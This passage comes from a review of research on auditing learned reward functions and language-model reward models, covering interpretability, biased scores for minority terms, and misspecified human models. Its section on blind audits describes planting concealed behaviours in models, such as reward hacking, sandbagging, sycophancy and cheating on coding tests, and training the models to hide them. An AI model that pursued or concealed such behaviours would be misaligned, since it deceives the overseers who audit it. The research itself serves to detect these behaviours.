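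A later experiment measured understanding in two ways that correspond to seeing what earns reward and predicting behaviour. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave people a 5 × 5 grid in which each square carried a reward between −1 and 1. Participants didn't see the exact rewards. They saw a coloured map that merged the squares into at most eight groups, some of which matched the real rewards well and some badly. They then ranked features by importance and drew the best route they could. The researchers scored each route as

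1 − (R(best) − R(drawn)) / (R(best) − R(worst)),

so if the best route earns 10 and the worst 0, a route that earns 7 scores 0.7.

Among the 45 people whose answers counted, both kinds of understanding fell as the map became less accurate. The rank correlations between error and feature ranking were −0.83 and −0.97 in the two versions of the grid, while those for routes were weaker, at −0.68 and −0.63. Workload rose with the complexity of the map, though in one version the rise could have been chance (p = 0.13). In another task, where people collected coloured samples, better explanations still went with better feature rankings but no longer with better routes. The researchers suspect this was because the pictures were more complicated.

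*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 experiment, also suggests that one display is seldom enough. It tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing which types of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

In these experiments, people read a reward or watched an agent. Two robot studies from 2026 tested whether an explanation helps people correct a reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The existing demonstrations had neglected one of these features. Before a participant gave new demonstrations, the robot gave no hint, moved the mug according to its current reward,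 or displayed a message naming the neglected feature.

People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. The learned reward improved by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the message named the feature, and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. Part of this gain came from the learning algorithm, which gave the named feature more weight only when the message had directed people to it. When Merker and colleagues applied that weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Five people preferred the message, five preferred to watch the robot move, and two wanted no hint.

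The team's follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced demonstrations with choices between two simulated movements. As before, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward in a study of 12 people, and participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Some of them disliked attending to one feature at a time, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others. These concerns had some support in the simulations, where the benefit of naming a single neglected feature peaked after a few questions and then declined. This happened because answers about the person's safety alone don't show how to weigh it against the laptop's, and much of ethics consists of such trade-offs.

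In both robot studies, the researchers told participants the four objectives in advance, and the message always named the right feature. The studies therefore show that people can use a correct explanation. An auditor has the harder task of noticing a value that nobody has pointed out.

### Is a reward at least easier to inspect than a policy?

Defenders of reward learning can accept most of these results and reply that the alternative is worse. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where they will end up, because the goal is simpler than the means. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow, because agents will become more complicated as they become more capable, while human objectives will stay about as complicated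 as they are now.

Auditors also have practical reasons to look at the reward itself. Training an agent just to see what it does can be expensive, and if it behaves badly, the auditor can't tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. The first robot study also supports inspecting the reward, since people who watched the arm often failed to work out which part of the reward was wrong.

However, the visitor knows the goal because he and his friend agreed on it in words. A learned reward comes as a table of numbers or a network, and in the grid with the goal block it was harder to read than the agent's behaviour. Anyone watching that agent could see it walk to the goal, but discovering that its reward depended on having no goal in sight took saliency maps and hand-made images. In the cooking game, a spectator can likewise count the onions an agent gives away but needs a summary of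 some 4,000 weights to say what it values.

The airport example is also a poor model for ethics in one respect. The visitor can predict the destination, but a pedestrian outside a school cares about how the friend drives there. Inspecting the reward will help if it contains a clear penalty for endangering people, but if good driving is only a by-product of other rewards, the auditor still has to work out the policy.

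Researchers have mostly studied how to explain an agent's behaviour rather than its reward function. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It has no category for explaining the reward, although some of the methods use the reward to explain the other three. The claim that rewards are easier to inspect is plausible when the reward is a short list of weighted features, but there is little evidence that it holds for larger functions.

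### The price of readable features

A short list of features also leaves open why a number is what it is. Merker and colleagues model a demonstrator who attends to some features more than others. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how consistently the person attends to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If the mug passes the laptop at all sorts of distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been busy keeping the mug level. A standard learner would report a low weight in both cases, and an auditor who read it as indifference could be wrong.

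Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) raise a related problem in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, that it is hard to tell from a reward alone how aggressive or flexible a doctor is. They prefer to fit a model with separate parameters for things like biased beliefs and the effort of deciding. This tells the reader more, but they acknowledge that the analyst chooses the parameters, so a readable description covers behaviour only in terms that someone selected beforehand.

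The choice of features can also make a readable reward misleading. In another example from Michaud and colleagues, a machine watches people drive, and the brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever they brake. The machine learns to reward braking when the light is on. If the designer has listed the light as a feature but left out the pedestrian in the road, the reward will be easy to read but will give the wrong reason for braking.

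Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidate features already exists and use a language model to decide which matter. In the first study, they asked GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and successfully, and their program looked for neglected features only among those. In the second, the program initially assumes that any feature the model classifies as irrelevant has a weight near zero. This is sensible for an apple on the table, and it spares people pointless questions. But a demonstrator may have an unusual concern, such as never moving a cup of coffee over a prayer book. If the language model classifies the book as irrelevant, the robot won't ask about it, and the list of weights will show a value near zero that the demonstrator never expressed.

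## Can the reward models used to train language models be audited?

Unlike the robot arm, the reward model behind a chatbot has no list of features for someone to read. It is a language model that outputs a single number as its score. The reward models in the audits below have between 2 and 27 billion weights, compared with about 4,000 in the cooking game.

The score also has no fixed zero. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so adding 5 points to every answer's score changes nothing, much as potential-based shaping changed nothing in the returned-wallet example. An auditor can therefore learn little from a single score, but can learn something by comparing the scores of two answers to the same question.

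Some developers do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, adjusts the language model itself until it favours the answers that raters chose. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, point out that this leaves auditors with no explicit reward model to inspect. Much of the same team describe a partial way round the problem in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). In the ideal case, training with a reward r turns a starting model π₀ into a final model π with

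π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

where x is the question, y is the answer and β is now the strength with which training follows the reward. Turned round, this gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each question.

Suppose β = 1, and training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 4% and leaves another at 10%. The first answer's reward is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points higher than the second's. An auditor with the model from before and after training can therefore compute a reward without seeing a reward model. The ratio of the two models' probabilities is mostly noise for answers that neither would give, so the team give more weight to answers that at least one is likely to produce.

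Both calculations require access to the models. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so most of what follows concerns models published by smaller groups.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models from a public leaderboard and used each to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

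Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks". The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but it ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its entire vocabulary.

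The researchers suspect that such words appear too often in the answers that raters rejected as harmful, so the model learned to penalise the words themselves. They didn't test this, but another of their results fits the explanation. When they searched for bad answers several tokens long, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing" questions. If the model had learned to rate Jews negatively, it should have scored the word highly as an answer to the "worst thing" question. It seems more likely that the model penalises any mention of the group, which could still do harm by teaching a chatbot to avoid the subject.

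The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For the "worst thing" question, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

For a human comparison, the team used a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. If we pick two items at random, an average reward model and the visitors put them in the same order roughly 65% of the time, and two reward models agree with each other about 78% of the time. (Both figures convert the rank correlations in the paper, 0.29 and 0.55, and ignore ties.) Some of the disagreements were enormous, given that the list had only a little over 7,000 items:

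| Item | Rank among visitors | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The visitors saw pictures and probably don't represent the public, so not every gap in this table is the model's error. But the gap in the last row is hard to defend.

The main strength of this method is that an auditor doesn't have to guess the fault in advance. The question didn't mention sexuality or race, but the problem still appeared because the researchers scored every possible one-token answer. They couldn't do this for longer answers, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token answers, so they used a search that can miss some. The auditor also has to choose the question, and the scores show what earns reward in this unusual test but not where the preference came from.

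### Values that came with the pretrained model

The difference between love and freedom was puzzling because the developer had trained both reward models on the same preference data. The 2026 follow-up looked for the cause in the language models from which the reward models were built. Developers make a large reward model by taking a language model that has already learned to continue enormous amounts of text and adapting it to give scores.

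Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, but it appeared at the top of the rankings, where it should matter most for training a chatbot. On average, the ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in Llama-based models.

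These ten models also differed in their developers, data and size, so the team trained its own. It built one reward model from a small Llama and another from a small Gemma, using the same 77,000 preferences and the same settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to mitigate the difference. Even that amount didn't close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen. Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also remained far apart, possibly because that group's method deliberately preserves abilities of the original language model.

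The same pattern was present before any reward training. The pretrained Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words than the pretrained Gemma did. When the team computed the reward that would turn a small Gemma chatbot into a small Llama one, "Freedom" ranked first among some 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark.

The team changed the base model and kept the rest of the training fixed, so the experiment provides causal evidence, which few audits of reward models do. But Llama and Gemma differ in their design as well as their pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. If the text is responsible, as the researchers believe, then the raters supplied only some of the values in the reward model. The rest came from the people who wrote the pretraining text, who weren't chosen for their values.

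Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found something similar without looking at a reward model. They gave language models short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from research on human politeness, in which the probability of a reply is proportional to

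exp(α × (ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × image)).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with α in place of β. "Image" is how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, and the three ω's are the weights to infer. In effect, Murthy and colleagues did inverse reinforcement learning on language models. They compared eight training set-ups, which combined two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, one of them DPO. The inferred weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. An auditor can use this approach on a commercial chatbot without access to its parameters, but it can only detect an imbalance among the three goals in the formula.

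### Looking inside the network

An auditor with the weights can try to trace a score through the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this and tests it on two reward models with 8 billion weights each, using about 695 pairs of answers per model. Both networks have 32 layers, and each layer has two parts that add to the values in a running list of numbers. In the simpler model, the final score is a weighted sum of that list, so it splits exactly into 64 contributions, one from each part, plus a contribution from the input and a constant. Nadaf calls this split attribution.

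In both models, attribution ranked one part of the last layer among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. Nadaf then checked these results by patching, which means recording one part's activity while the network reads the worse answer, inserting it while the network reads the better answer, and measuring how much the score changes. For a pair about helpfulness, patching the part with the largest attributed contribution had almost no effect, while patching a part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between attribution and patching averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

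These averages come from only three pairs per model, because patching a single pair takes about half an hour, but they are enough to show that a neat attribution chart can be wrong about causes. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundant routes in the network, which let other parts compensate when a late one changes. But patching doesn't locate a value either, because corrupting the first layer makes every later layer work from the wrong text, whatever the model has learned to reward.

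Another experiment in the paper suggests that adding a direction to a network's activity may change the score for reasons other than the concept the direction is labelled with. Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts and added it artificially to measure its effect on the score. In one model, adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 per unit, and adding "hedging", which is close to its opposite, raised it by 0.71. "Agreement" and "verbosity" raised it most, yet in separate tests the same model gave lower scores to sycophantic and longer answers. Those tests used only two or three pairs each, so their results may be wrong. It is also possible that all six directions contain some general quality of a good answer.

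Sparse autoencoders let researchers find a reward model's features first and label them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into the middle of a reward model and removed the layers above it. The score is then Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. Their larger model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

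GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, named the features by reading passages that activated them. It described one as covering ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another as calculations and programming. Changing a feature's weight has an exact effect on the score, and Zhang and colleagues report that they could shift the rewards for safety-related answers this way with little change elsewhere. The weights therefore have a causal effect on the score, although the features' names still rest on correlation. The passages behind the "calculations" feature include a final answer in a box and some advice on reusable code, so the feature may reward good mathematics or only text that looks mathematical.

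The same doubt applies to *SparseRM* (2025), which used ready-made features of a Gemma model to predict which answers are truthful. Of the ten most prominent features, four were clearly about whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

Nobody chooses these features in advance, so they could reveal a value the auditor did not expect. But auditors can name a feature only if text in their sample activates it, so a feature that responds to a rare kind of request will probably stay unnamed.

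### Building the reward from named concepts

Designers can avoid the naming problem by naming the concepts in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025), a network scores each answer on ten concepts, including honesty, safety, correctness and readability. A second network weights each concept based on the question, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

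In an invented example, honesty has weight 2 and readability has weight 1 for one question. Answer A scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for readability, so its reward is 2.0. Answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9, so its reward is 1.5. The weighted scores show that A won because of honesty, which put it 1.2 points ahead, while readability put it only 0.7 behind. The weights may be quite different for the next question, so an auditor would need to read them more than once.

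The experiment mainly tested a way to reduce the work of labelling every pair of answers on ten concepts. The program requests only the labels predicted to teach the model most. The model learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, and it predicted preferences about as well either way. However, GPT-4o provided the concept labels, and the pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has no explicit human preference labels, so the experiment measured how well one model reproduces another model's use of words like "honesty".

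In such a system, each concept score causes part of the reward, but nothing ensures that the "honesty" score measures only honesty. Training pushes the network to predict preferences as well as concept labels, so the score could also absorb a penalty for naming a minority. An auditor can see the ten concept scores clearly but would have very little chance of noticing an unexpected influence like this one. Laguna and colleagues found a related problem when they used language models that had probably already seen UltraFeedback. The concepts were strongly correlated inside those models, and extra concept labels didn't help.

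### Turning choices back into principles

The audit can also start from the raters' choices, before any reward model exists. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that prompts a language model for principles that would explain the choices, groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests which help to reproduce the raters' choices. The result is a short list of principles in plain English, called a constitution.

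A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose the principles are to prefer accurate, short and friendly answers. One answer is accurate but long and blunt, and the other is short and friendly but wrong. A majority vote among the principles selects the wrong answer, while a rule that puts accuracy first selects the accurate one.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters how a list of principles is applied, using three datasets and six set-ups of language models. A language model that read the list predicted 64.5% of the raters' choices on new pairs of answers, where guessing would get 50%. A majority vote among the same principles predicted 60.7%, and the two procedures agreed only 73% of the time. When two different language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed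 on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task.

The researchers then removed weak principles early and had a language model rewrite borderline ones. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%, and the majority vote performed nearly as well as the language model. But the best accuracy rose by only about one point, to 65.5%, so about a third of the choices remained unexplained.

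Lists with quite different content could also predict equally well. This is another form of underdetermination, so a principle on the list may only correlate with the raters' real reasons. The method can produce principles that no auditor had in mind, but the improved version discards any principle that applies to too few pairs, so it would probably miss a prejudice that shows up in one pair in a thousand.

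An audit of the data can also miss values that don't come from the data. A list extracted from the 77,000 preferences in the Llama and Gemma experiment would be the same for both reward models, although one leaned towards freedom and the other towards love.

### Blind tests of auditors

There is no definitive record of what a real reward model values to check an audit against, so if the audit overlooks something, no one may find out. Researchers can get round this by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found it. In another 2025 exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that prompting alone was not enough to identify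 models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising proposals to regulate AI. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all had further training not to reveal it. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

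With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools sampled the model's text in unusual ways and used a second language model to produce many varied inputs. Letting the model continue raw text outside the chat format raised success to 58%. Another tool made the model write the user's messages. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which exposed a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

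Tools that look inside the network did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though for one model they raised detection of the bias against regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Some text-sampling tools reached 15. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tool set-up to matter less as investigators improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they used it.

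The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. It did best on models that had read descriptions of the behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Learning ethics from demonstrations is closer to this harder case.

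In other ways the test was easier than a real audit. The investigator knew there was something to find, and a program with the answer key picked the correct guess from the ten. The researchers also planted each behaviour with narrow training, which earlier work suggests leaves readable traces in a network. A tendency that a model absorbs gradually from its pretraining text may not leave such traces.

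## How do human mistakes turn into learned values?

Ordinary mistakes can introduce a value that nobody intended into a reward. People overlook things, misjudge how long a job will take and give in to temptations they would rather resist. A learner that treats each lapse as a choice will record it as something the person values. This section considers people who want something decent and fail to do it, since people with objectionable values cause a different problem.

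### Too much change

In an invented example, a shop assistant sometimes gives a customer too much change, and an observer records that the customer returns the excess 30% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 estimates that keeping the money is worth ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more to her than returning it.

Now suppose that she notices the error only 40% of the time and returns the money in 75% of those cases. Since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, the observer's records look the same. But she only makes a choice when she notices, and for those occasions the formula gives ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in favour of returning, so the learner's estimate has the wrong sign.

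This is misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes people choose and how they actually choose. More data won't fix it, because the recorded rate will settle at 30% and the learner will become more confident in its estimate of 0.85. A machine that acts on the result will also behave worse than the customer. She knowingly keeps the money 10% of the time, but a machine that counts its change correctly and maximises the inferred reward would keep it every time.

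The same 30% supports very different values, depending on how often she notices:

| She notices the error | She returns the money when she notices | Value of returning minus value of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 30% | −0.85 |
| 80% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 32% | 94% | 2.71 |

A wrong β does less damage here, because it changes the size of the inferred gap but not its sign. Random carelessness can move a person's choices towards 50:50 but not past it. An oversight can move them past it, because it always ends with her keeping the money.

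*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind, where the learner is wrong about which options the person could consider. In one example, a shopper cannot judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, and a robot that doesn't realise this learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback looks to the robot like the worst possible feedback for the true reward, so the robot moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Other such errors did less harm, so a designer who is unsure which options the person could consider may be able to err on the safer side.

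The raters who train language models can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose one answer is accurate and the other reads better but contains a false claim. The 30% of raters who check the claim choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 20% of the time. The accurate answer then wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.36 below the other answer, even though every rater may have wanted accuracy.

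The accuracy of the learned values depends heavily on whether the learner models the demonstrator's flaw correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) inferred rewards from simulated demonstrators with various kinds of irrationality, using either the correct model of the irrationality or an assumption of Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the type of irrationality did. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a reward at the bottom because it can't see the one at the top. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

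### Explanations that fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that a learner can't work out both a person's values and her flaws from her behaviour unless somebody supplies further assumptions.

A person's behaviour can be modelled as the result of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R), and every pair of planner and reward that produces π fits the data perfectly.

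Suppose that a customer always returns a surplus banknote and always keeps a surplus coin. At least five pairs explain this:

| What she wants | How she plans | What a perfect planner with her reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To return all surplus money | Pursues what she wants but overlooks coins | Return notes and coins |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Returns notes and keeps coins whatever the reward | Anything |
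| To return notes and keep coins | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Return notes, keep coins |
| To keep notes and return coins | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep notes, return coins |
| To keep all surplus money | Acts as if her wants were reversed, and overlooks coins | Keep notes and coins |

Together, these explanations could be used to justify every possible way of handling notes and coins. The middle three are degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call the proof of this trivial.

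A machine that picks the wrong explanation can lose a lot. Suppose the best policy under some reward scores 10 and the worst scores 0, and the machine can't determine whether people want this reward or its negative. A policy that scores 4 loses 6 points if people want the reward, and one that scores 7 loses 7 if they want the negative, because it then scores −7 when 0 was available. Every policy risks losing at least 5, half of the worst possible loss. An earlier draft of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), proves this bound in general.

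### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so any explanation that fits must contain that behaviour and can't be much shorter than a plain record of it. The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that record. For the third row of the table, the program needs the record, an instruction to give a reward of 1 for each recorded action, and a short loop that picks the action with the highest reward.

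A sensible explanation needs more than this, because it has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to state how strong the effect is for each.

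The fifth row is even harder to exclude. It differs from the first only by a minus sign on the reward and another on the planner, so the two explanations are almost the same length. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

These results assume that the learner already knows the person's complete policy and the environment, so further observation would add nothing. The policy is a fixed rule without randomness, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, though Mindermann and Armstrong say they chose this setting mainly for convenience. The programming language must be reasonable, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Most importantly, the results assume that the learner has no information about the planner beyond a preference for simplicity.

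Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than degenerate ones. Their reason is that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and within one person, so an explanation that agrees with anyone's judgement must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Their conclusion hardly depends on this conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were as short as the others, they would only tie on simplicity, and the explanation with the signs reversed would still be among them.

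The theorem is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to extract values from behaviour with no assumptions about people, and it is much less of one for a designer willing to make some. People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and to do, which they call normative assumptions, and they see "no reason for despair". (Whether anyone ought to follow the values inferred this way is a further question.)

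### Writing the bias into the model

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate distinguish two ways of reducing the mismatch. Researchers can add detail to the model of the person by hand or try to learn the model from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Unlike discounting by the usual constant factor γ, this rule can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose k = 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. When the café is 5 steps away and the doughnut shop is 3, the café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut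 shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, 2 steps further on, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so the person now prefers the doughnut.

A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, so it takes the short route past the doughnut shop and ends up inside. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Evans and colleagues' program allows for both types, as well as agents that don't discount, and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together.

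In the main test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people shown the same three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 points, although the usual formula for 50 people gives about 14. With either margin, opinion may have been evenly split.

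The agent was a drawing on a grid, so it had no true preferences for the program or the people to get right. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step, and they wanted more realistic tasks and a better standard than human guesses. Armstrong and Mindermann note in their draft that the program considered only six kinds of planner, none of which worked against its own interests, so its successful inference was unsurprising. They don't mean this as a criticism, since some assumptions are unavoidable.

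Designers who specify a human bias by hand can also choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student has probably underestimated the work. A learning system that assumes hyperbolic discounting is the only bias might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

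### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner, so that nobody would need to specify the bias. Their demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One agent planned optimally. The other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, and underconfident about the same thing. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, for a total of twelve.

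Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One of their methods also used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It learned the planner from these, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

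The researchers scored each inferred reward by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn using it. The two group averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each demonstrator.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
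| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns the bias without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better on average than assuming one, but much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. When the demonstrator was not noisy, learning the bias worked no better than assuming that the demonstrator chose optimally.

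The last row shows why Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. A neural network plans only approximately, and replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for the optimal demonstrator from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that approximate planning lowers the score far more than learning the bias raises it, and that for the foreseeable future machines need a middle ground between learned models and known human biases. Their figures support the first conclusion for the demonstrators without noise, but for most of the noisy ones, the exact planner did far worse than the networks that learned the bias.

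Another result bears directly on the theorem. When the second method started without the network trained to plan optimally, its score fell from 86% to 3%, yet it predicted demonstrators' behaviour better. In new grids, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started with the network. So a model can predict a person well while its account of what she values is almost useless, and a designer who chooses models by their predictive accuracy may pick the wrong one.

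All of this was in simulation, where the researchers knew the true rewards. Shah and colleagues also doubt that real people have the same biases in different tasks, since they may use different rules of thumb for each.

### How much does a small error matter?

No model of human choice is perfect, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In the customer example, it often does. If the customer notices the error 40% of the time but the learner assumes 50%, the learner infers a gap of 0.41 instead of 1.10. It still concludes that she prefers to return the money, and would conclude the opposite only if its estimate exceeded 60%.

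Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first showed that a learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when its model of the human is almost correct. They measured the difference between the assumed and true policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree. They proved that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, this divergence can be arbitrarily small in every situation for some demonstrator, while the squared error in the learned reward's parameters is more than half of the largest possible value.

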